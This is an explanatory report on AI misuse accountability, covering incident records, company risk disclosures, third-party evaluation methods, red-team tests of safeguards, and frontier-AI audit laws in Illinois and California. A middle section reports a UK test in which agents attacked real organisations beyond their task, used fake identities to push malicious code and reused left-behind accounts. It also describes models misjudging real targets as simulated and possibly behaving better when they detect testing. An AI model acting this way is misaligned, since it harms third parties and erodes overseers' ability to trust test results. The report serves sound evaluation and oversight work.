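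Smaller apps may get less attention. The Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) cites an investigation that found dozens of "nudify" apps in the Apple and Google stores in January. The stores' reviewers had apparently approved apps whose main purpose was misuse, so better information from the developers of the underlying models would hardly have helped.

### Who appears in incident records, and what companies disclose

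The Grok images were easy to trace because the chatbot posted them under its own name. In many other cases nobody can identify the companies involved. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. They used language models to identify the deployer, provider and upstream provider in each incident, and checked a sample against a human coder. Following the EU's AI Act, they defined the deployer as whoever used the system under its own authority, and the provider as whoever supplied it under its own name. The *upstream provider* supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred, such as a foundation model inside another company's app.

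Under their rules, a platform whose own AI answers people in public is the deployer, as X is in the Grok case. A gang that runs a scam for money is also a deployer, so the gang in the fraud case would count as one. The term doesn't cover someone who makes a fake nude of an ex-partner for private revenge. The models agreed with each other less often about deployers than about providers, perhaps because news reports are vaguer about who was using a system than about who made it.

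Deliberate misuse accounted for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents, or 43%. The records for 1,706 of those misuse incidents list no provider or deployer, so victims, regulators and initial developers often can't tell from the records which company could have stopped the misuse.

Allmendinger and colleagues then asked whether companies had warned of such harms in advance. In filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, companies listed on US stock markets must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers could compare 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after. In half of them, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. This measure is lenient, because even a vague sentence about flawed AI could count as a disclosure.

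Companies that only deployed a system gave the least warning:

| The company's role in the incident | Incidents whose type of risk it had already disclosed |
| --- | --- |
| Provider only | 58% |
| Provider and deployer | 38% |
| Deployer only | 24% |

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss risks specific to AI. A provider can also change a system without telling the companies that use it. But the gap may partly reflect which companies are in the sample. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk in 93% of its incidents, and many of its crashes probably fall in the first row because a private driver does not count as a deployer.

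The results are weaker for misuse than for accidents. Misuse made up only 8% of the 1,901 incidents, about 150, because so many offenders and companies were unidentified or not listed in the US. The comparison leaves out private companies such as X and OpenAI, though the researchers linked OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The main count also excluded upstream providers, and including them added just 53 incidents.

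In 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, a category that includes intimate deepfakes of individuals, companies never disclosed the type of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the victims bear most of this harm and that it rarely costs the company much, partly because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A filing meant for investors can therefore leave it out. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. Some made their products safer afterwards, as Snap did by adding safeguards to its chatbot, but the researchers attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to the filings.

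## How third-party evaluators test a model for misuse risk

Outsiders can learn little about what a model can do from investor filings, and they can't easily check a developer's own test results. A third-party evaluator gets access to the model, often before release. It agrees the terms of the test with the developer, measures what the model can do and attacks its safeguards. It then compares the results with what an attacker could do without the model, reports the uncertainty and tests again after any fix. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, sees such tests, "where appropriate", as a way to confirm safety claims, add an independent method and supply extra expertise.

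### Agreeing the terms

The evaluator first needs a precise question, such as whether the model, working alone for a day, can take over a small company's network starting from one stolen password. "Is this model good at hacking?" is too vague to test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the EU), tells evaluators to write down why they are testing, define the capability and list what the test leaves out.

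The developer and evaluator then agree on how much access the evaluator gets. If the evaluator can test only the public version, refusals may hide what the model can do. The developer can avoid this by supplying a version without refusal training and switching off the filters around it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels, because the EU's code of practice for model providers requires "appropriate" access without defining the term.

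| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the company shares | When it might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | A list of safeguards; brief statements about its own tests | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see some of its internal activity | Its test methods and sample sizes; how accurate its filters are | A large jump in capability |
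| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings in full | Full test reports and transcripts; direct access to the filters | A release that depends on the result |

Deeper access can save time. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only send requests needs about 30,000 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing it. An evaluator who can also see the probability the model assigns to each word can estimate the chance of that answer directly.

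Companies worry that evaluators could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts and logs of everything the evaluator opens, can deal with most of this. The model can also stay on the developer's servers throughout.

Time is often the tighter limit. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators got about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, and Apollo, another outside evaluator, got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough to run existing tests and try obvious jailbreaks, but rarely long enough to build a new test, work out why a run failed and repeat it. A longer testing period adds delay, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime,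 so the evaluator may end up testing a version that is never released.

A company can partly make up for a short test by sharing its own results. OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but an evaluator who cannot see those results has to take it on trust. Checking the records behind it is closer to an auditor's job.

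### Who may publish, and who pays

An evaluator's findings are of little use to the public if the developer can suppress them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

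Critics doubt this would work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects commercial and political motives to decide what gets cut. Both fear that evaluators with a desk at the company will grow too friendly with its staff to criticise them. But some friendliness is hard to avoid if evaluators talk to employees, which Chiodo says they need to do because a million documents can be as useless as none.

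Some redaction is unavoidable, since a report explaining how to get past a filter on nerve agents would help people who want to make them. But someone independent, rather than the company, could settle disputes over what to cut, and the evaluator could tell readers whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

Payment creates a similar conflict, because an evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it tests has a reason to please them. Philanthropy has supplied some of the money instead, but an article in Tech Policy Press called it unpredictable and insufficient, and proposed that frontier companies pay into a common fund. Under that plan, the Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

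With a fund, evaluators would depend less on money from the company whose model they are testing. They would still depend on the industry as a whole, so it would matter a great deal who chose them. A company could also still deny evaluators access to its next model if it disliked their report. Government evaluators do not need the company's money, but they can lose access in the same way if they test only with its consent.

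### Automated tests of capability

In an automated test, software gives the model a fixed set of tasks and grades the answers, often with the help of another language model. Evaluators can repeat the test cheaply and use it to compare many models. It measures what share of those tasks a model completes under the test conditions.

A high score may be misleading if the developer trained the model on the questions. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping questions or answers private. NIST has started a programme of independent tests on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The automatic grader may also be wrong, so the International Network advises comparing its marks with human ones on a representative sample. The Network also warns that automation can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily mark. A virology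 quiz, for example, is easy to mark but gives only weak evidence of whether someone could grow a virus.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a completed task proves a model can do at least that much. A low score is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may not have found the right approach. A poor prompt, for example, can make a capable model look weak. Evaluators therefore try different prompts and tools, and should record each change.

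UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, on short hacking tasks and a long one. The short tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find data hidden in a computer system. According to the summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. The long task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

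Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate, calculated as in the fine-tuners' refusal test, runs from 11% to 60%. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in five |
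| --- | --- |
| 11% | 44% |
| 30% | 83% |
| 60% | 99% |

Even the lowest figure is worrying for a company whose network resembles the simulated one. But real defenders may notice a failed attempt and lock the attacker out, which would make later attempts harder.

Anthropic offers a later model, Mythos 5, only by invitation, through a programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. That caution is consistent with the test results, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic based its release decision on an outside evaluation.

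### Expert attacks on safeguards

To find out whether an attacker could reach those capabilities in the public version, the evaluator turns the safeguards back on and asks experts to get past them. If they succeed, the evaluator knows the safeguards can be bypassed and roughly how much work it took. If they give up after 40 hours, a more skilled attacker with 400 hours may still succeed.

UK AISI's large-scale attacks on 22 anonymised models show how unreliable safeguards can be. Raconteur reports that 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts, and that every model was vulnerable. The second finding is more informative than the ratio, which is a poor guide to ordinary use because it depends on the attackers' skill and on how often they repeated a trick that worked.

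An evaluator with direct access to the filters can also find out which layer failed. Suppose a filter catches 95 of 100 dangerous requests, but the model would answer all 100 with the filter off. The combined result would look good only because of the filter.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that realistic misuse tests may be too dangerous or unethical to run, for instance if they involve making a volatile substance or intimate images of a real person. Evaluators instead use stand-ins, such as a harmless chemical that takes similar skill to make. They then have to explain why success with the stand-in is evidence about the real task.

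### Comparing people with and without the model

Neither of those tests measures how much the model helps a person. An evaluator can measure that with a controlled trial, often called a human uplift study. The evaluator randomly assigns people to two groups, gives both the same task and lets only one group use the model. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model.

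In an invented trial, 80 biology students try to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. Of the 40 with the model, 14 succeed. Of the 40 with only internet search, 8 succeed:

- with the model: 14/40 = 35%
- without it: 8/40 = 20%
- difference: 15 percentage points, give or take about 19

The model may have helped a lot, but the data are also compatible with no help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the evaluator would need about 140 people in each group. At two days per participant, that would take 560 person-days of work, which is one reason a trial rarely fits into a week of access before release.

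The evaluator also has to choose what the second group may use, because the same model could look dangerous when compared with internet search alone but nearly harmless when compared with older models. If the second group has only internet search, the trial measures how much the model helps compared with having no AI. If the group may also use older models, the trial measures what the new one adds, which is closer to marginal risk as the U.S. AI Safety Institute defined it.

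A trial's results apply best to people like its participants. Students working for two days may benefit much more or much less from a model than a trained chemist who works for a year. Even so, a trial is stronger evidence than a benchmark. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that a test that takes few resources can suggest a dangerous capability that does not appear in more realistic conditions.

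### Reporting and retesting

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default, giving readers enough information to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it. UK AISI explains in a summary of the advice that evaluators should still withhold some details, such as test data on weapons or new jailbreaks. Publishing test questions could help attackers, and future models might learn the answers from them.

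After the developer tries to fix a weakness, the evaluator should repeat the original attack and then try variations the developer has not seen, because the fix may block only one wording and leave the underlying weakness in place.

### What tests of the model alone miss

People usually use a model through an application, which includes instructions, filters, stored information and tools that other companies may have added. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that these parts can strengthen, weaken or cancel each other's effects. In their example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. One component finds his messages about late-night work and another classifies the case as a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress, an escalation that a test of the language model alone would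 miss.

Misuse can depend on the application in the same way. The image model behind Grok could have had the same test results before and after X let people edit strangers' photos in public replies, but the risk was very different. Testing a bare model can also overstate the risk, because a good filter in the application may remove a danger that the evaluator reports.

Neumann and Singh want evaluators to examine the interactions between components as well as the finished product. Testing only the finished product can show that something went wrong but not which company should fix it. But an outside evaluator cannot do this for thousands of applications, so it makes more sense for the evaluator to test the model with a typical set of tools and for each deployer to test what it has added.

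### A test that reached real people

An evaluator that switches off a model's safeguards and sets it a hacking task also has a duty to people outside the test. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and allowed internet access so that the AI agents could download tools as a human attacker would. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs.

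Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. This was a case of misalignment because nobody had asked for the attack, although UK AISI was testing for misuse.

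Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The conditions were also unusual, because a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge within the rules. However, agents also behaved this way in other runs where they had everything they needed.

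Nobody was watching the agents live. UK AISI's general security monitoring detected suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert, told GitHub and the other affected parties it had identified, arranged to work with METR on an independent review, and paused its riskiest hacking tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the team had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and could resume most of the paused tests.

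Anthropic had found similar failures elsewhere. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents, a count it later raised to four, in tests that an outside partner had built. According to Anthropic, the tests told Claude that it had no internet access when, by mistake, it did. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence and that its security work had overlooked third-party evaluations above all. It now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

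1. *Isolate the test.* Allow no internet access by default, and check the settings before every evaluation.
2. *Test the container first.* Have the model try to escape, without internet access and under close supervision, and fix what it finds.
3. *Confirm that the task has a solution.* Agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for one outside the rules.
4. *State the limits as instructions.* "You should not access the internet" still works if someone has left a connection open. "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and the model may conclude that the real websites it sees are part of the simulation.
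5. *Watch the run live.* A monitor that knows the limits should alert a person and end the run when the model crosses them.

Isolating a model from the internet makes a test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet, so an evaluator may underestimate what attackers could do. UK AISI is trying to preserve some realism with controls that permit only certain connections. Anthropic will consider internet access for its pre-release models if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits. This gives the developer some influence over how outsiders test its model, which is reasonable for containment but would undermine the evaluation if the developer also used it to decide what the evaluator could look for.

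### Models that recognise a test

Live monitoring and isolation matter partly because a model may be wrong about whether its targets are real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the UK test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

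Good behaviour in a test is open to the same doubt. Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Apollo had raised a similar concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests.

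Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so evaluators cannot rely on that reasoning to tell whether a model has recognised them.

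Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when nothing suggests it is under scrutiny. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that this cannot reveal new problems before they happen, as pre-release testing is meant to do. When testing for dangerous capabilities, evaluators with AL2 access or better have a partial remedy, which is to fine-tune the model to do its best at the task. This doesn't help them test refusals, because fine-tuning changes the behaviour they want to measure.

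## What auditors verify and who may audit

A company, like a model, may behave better while it is being tested. An auditor can partly get around this by checking records that the company made before anyone asked to see them. The auditor then compares what the company did with what a law, an outside standard or the company's own published rules required. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the auditing institute AVERI, recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because a developer may protect its best-known product well and still neglect the versions it builds for particular customers or for its own staff.

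### An audit in seven steps

Take again the developer whose own rule requires a red team to attack its nerve-agent filter before every release. An audit of that rule could go like this:

1. *Fix the standard.* The auditor and the developer write down which rules, models and months the audit covers, and what would count as compliance. They have to decide, for example, whether a new version for a single customer is a "release". If they leave this until the records are open, each side will be tempted to choose the answer that suits it.
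2. *Secure independence and access.* The auditor discloses any money, shares or past jobs that connect its staff to the developer. The contract fixes a fee that doesn't depend on the result and gives the auditor a right to documents, systems and interviews. If the developer later refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues advise the auditor to assume that the missing evidence is unfavourable.
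3. *Collect evidence.* The auditor gathers the release log, the red team's reports and the executives' approvals, then interviews the people involved. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a toolkit for this, including a table of who is responsible for what at each stage and a set of interview questions for each of them.
4. *Test the controls.* A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as the rule that an executive must approve each release. The auditor asks whether the control would work if people followed it, then traces individual releases from test to approval to see whether they did. It may also repeat some of the red team's work or hire an evaluator to do so.
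5. *Report the findings.* The developer can correct factual errors in a draft. The auditor records any objections it rejects, and states what it examined, what it concluded and how confident it is.
6. *Publish.* The company's board gets the full report. The public gets a version without trade secrets or working jailbreaks.
7. *Follow up.* The auditor checks whether the developer fixed the problems, and whether the conclusions still hold after a new release or a change to the filter.

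The fourth step depends on how many releases the auditor checks. Suppose the developer made 60 releases last year and skipped the red team before 6 of them. If the auditor picks 10 releases at random, the chance that it misses all 6 is:

- (54/60) × (53/59) × … × (45/51) ≈ 32%

If the auditor picks 25 releases, the chance falls to about 3%. These figures assume that the auditor picks the sample, because a developer would be unlikely to choose releases it had skipped. The auditor also has to confirm that there were only 60 releases. A release missing from the log can't be sampled, so the auditor should compare the log with another record, such as the list of models running on the company's servers.

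### The audit rule in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor once a year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to comply.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act. Under that section, the developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and avoid materially false statements about these risks. The duty to report serious incidents to the state is in another section, so the auditor apparently doesn't have to check whether the developer reported them all.

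The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. It gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect real secrets, but they could also leave the auditor with too little evidence for anyone else to check its work later.

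The report must contain:

- whether the developer substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts
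- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer does the redacting itself and may remove material as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

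The state therefore relies on the company to redact the report properly. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. Suppose the auditor finds that a certain phrasing defeats the nerve-agent filter, and that an executive knew this and released the model anyway. The developer would be right to remove the phrasing, but it might also remove the passage about the executive and call it a trade secret. The attorney general would have to suspect this from the redacted copy, and might then need a formal investigation to get the full text. Lawmakers seem to have expected the state to obtain some full reports, because they exempted such reports from public records requests.

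The Illinois General Assembly capped civil penalties at $1 million the first time a developer violates the Act and at $3 million each time after that. A developer can incur them by skipping the audit or breaking its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so victims cannot use it to claim compensation.

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a moderately thorough audit would cost around $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save about as much as it risked in penalties. But it would also attract a lot of attention, and the penalty for its next violation could be three times as large.

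The Act doesn't require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations. Next year's auditor can check whether anything changed, but a developer that complied with the letter of its framework may have little reason to do more. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that companies consider a trial audit before 2028, which would at least let them find and fix problems early.

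### How a weak framework can pass

The main weakness of the Illinois audit is that the developer writes most of the standard it is audited against. The Act requires the developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators, but sets no minimum for how strict each approach must be.

A company that expects an audit has a reason to make vaguer promises. Suppose one developer promises 400 hours of expert attacks on every new model but manages only 350 before one release, while another promises "appropriate testing" and spends an afternoon on it. The first developer's auditor may have to report a deviation, and the company could face a penalty. The second developer's auditor will struggle to find a breach, although that developer's model is much more likely to have undiscovered weaknesses.

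Some parts of the Act counter this. The framework is public, so customers, journalists and rival companies can see how little it requires. A developer that makes a material change to it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, so a strict auditor could criticise a developer for testing for only an afternoon. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to do so, and the developer can hire a less strict one the next year.

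Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. The second developer could then follow its own policies and still get a poor report. Auditors would need an agreed standard of good practice that is specific enough to set a minimum number of testing hours.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment can overlook the most important ways risks arise, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

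The second of these warnings applies to Illinois. The Act covers only catastrophic risks, for which it sets the same thresholds of deaths, injuries and damage as California's law. An auditor could approve a developer's entire framework without checking whether its image model generates fake nudes of schoolgirls or its chatbot helps fraudsters. A developer that advertised the audit result as proof of general safety would mislead people who had not read the Act.

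### How much an audit can find

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose describing this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors mostly trust the company not to lie at the lower levels, but at the highest level they assume that it may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost |
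| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access, some internal documents, the company's formal statements | Practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Also internal records, interviews across several departments, and repeats of some company tests | Problems in areas it did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
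| AAL-3 | Several years | Also full access to models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, checks of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 might be ready by mid-year. They expected AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest, and only with heavy investment. AAL-4 is meant for very high stakes, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

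The Illinois Act doesn't specify an assurance level. An auditor with the access the Act provides for could probably reach something like AAL-2. Another could just read the documents, interview a few managers and still produce a report with the same seven parts. The report must describe the auditor's methods, so an expert could distinguish the two audits if the developer left enough of that description in the published copy.

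Even a careful audit can go out of date quickly. If the developer loosens its filter a week after the auditor leaves, the report no longer describes the current product. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They suggest that an audit's conclusion should be valid only for stated conditions, such as a particular model and filter setting, and that a material change should automatically suspend or downgrade the conclusion until the auditor reviews it. Matters that change slowly, such as staff responsibilities, could wait for a yearly review. This approach would suit companies that release new models every few weeks better than an annual report would, but nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

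### Rules on who may audit

Illinois requires an audit but leaves the developer to find a competent auditor. California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires any developer to hire one.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces one of the laws in full, defines an independent verification organisation (IVO) as an auditor that the state has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

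A developer may still choose an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit of that system under a standard identified by the agency is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it. For example, if a company that sold a "nudification" app presented a clean audit, the victim could answer that the auditor had never tested the app on photographs of real people. Courts will therefore have to look at what each audit covered, which seems better than treating every audit as a defence.

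An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety and provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the final law, the agency draws on existing standards and consults working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The other law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, presumably because their profession already has similar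 rules.

Before passing AB 1405, lawmakers weakened its rules on auditors moving to or from the companies they audit. An early version would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while taking part in its audit. It also bans relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair independence, which might include recent employment at the company. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. They accept that few people are qualified, and suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties.

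The table compares these laws with the other American measures.

| Measure | Status | What it does | Must developers have an audit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Requires yearly audits from 2028 | Yes, large frontier developers |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Sets criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Opens a registry by 1 January 2029 | No |
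| Virginia HB 797 and SB 384 | Enacted in 2026 | Order a study of IVOs | No |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft as of July 2026 | Would have the federal government license and oversee IVOs | Yes, large frontier developers, if it becomes law |

Virginia may be the next state to act. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills, says it expects Virginia's study to lead to a licensing bill in early 2027. The federal draft, which has sponsors from both parties, would require large developers to hire auditors and have the government decide who qualifies, two measures that Illinois and California have separated.

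The first Illinois audits start to fall due on the date of California's deadline for publishing its criteria, a year before California must open its registry. Illinois developers will therefore probably choose their first auditors without much help from either the criteria or the registry. A California designation could later help an auditor show the competence that Illinois requires, but Illinois has not said that it would be enough.

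### The White House accord

Audits also feature in a voluntary accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's main subjects. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their AI systems work as the designers intended, according to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (The Straits Times, 2026). They also promised to work to stop their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

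Whether a system works as intended is an awkward test for misuse. The feature that let people edit strangers' photos with Grok arguably worked as X designed it, and a model that writes a persuasive letter for a fraudster is doing what its developer trained it to do. An auditor could still cover misuse if the developer had written down which requests the model should refuse. A successful jailbreak would then show that the system does not work as intended. But the developer would again be setting the standard.

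The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on five, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. By 31 December 2026 each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
- hire an external auditor
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls

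By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

None of the five commitments includes a standard for the audit, a minimum level of access or a duty to publish the findings. Stan points out that the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, a month before its own minimum standards are due. Hiring the auditor that early could be useful if it gets to criticise a draft, but it will have little to check compliance against until the standards exist.

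The pledge should still produce contracts between auditors and leading developers a year before Illinois requires them. If the companies published the terms, outsiders could see what access the auditors had. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding, and Trump has said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety.

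The accord in its present form probably can't replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead only if that document requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.

### The comparison with financial audits

Supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits. The Transparency Coalition notes that large accounting firms stake their reputation on a company's figures, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The comparison is useful partly because it shows what AI auditing lacks.

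In both fields the company usually pays its own auditor. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result, but auditors, like evaluators, may still want to please the companies that pay them. Other professions limit this risk by treating a client as too important if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's income. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay within the 15% limit and ten to stay within the 10% limit. There may not be many more large frontier developers than that. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI auditors may need a higher limit or other kinds of work. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't rely directly on the audited company, and would require another source of payment at AAL-3.

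A careless financial auditor faces lawsuits and professional discipline. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron and similar scandals, inspects the audits of listed companies and can punish the firms that perform them. Illinois has no such body for AI auditors. The Act's penalties apply to the developer. The lead auditor must sign the report, but the Act sets no penalty for an auditor that overlooks an obvious failure. California, by contrast, will be able to remove a bad auditor's designation or registration. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, similar to the Board, with government approval of its standards.

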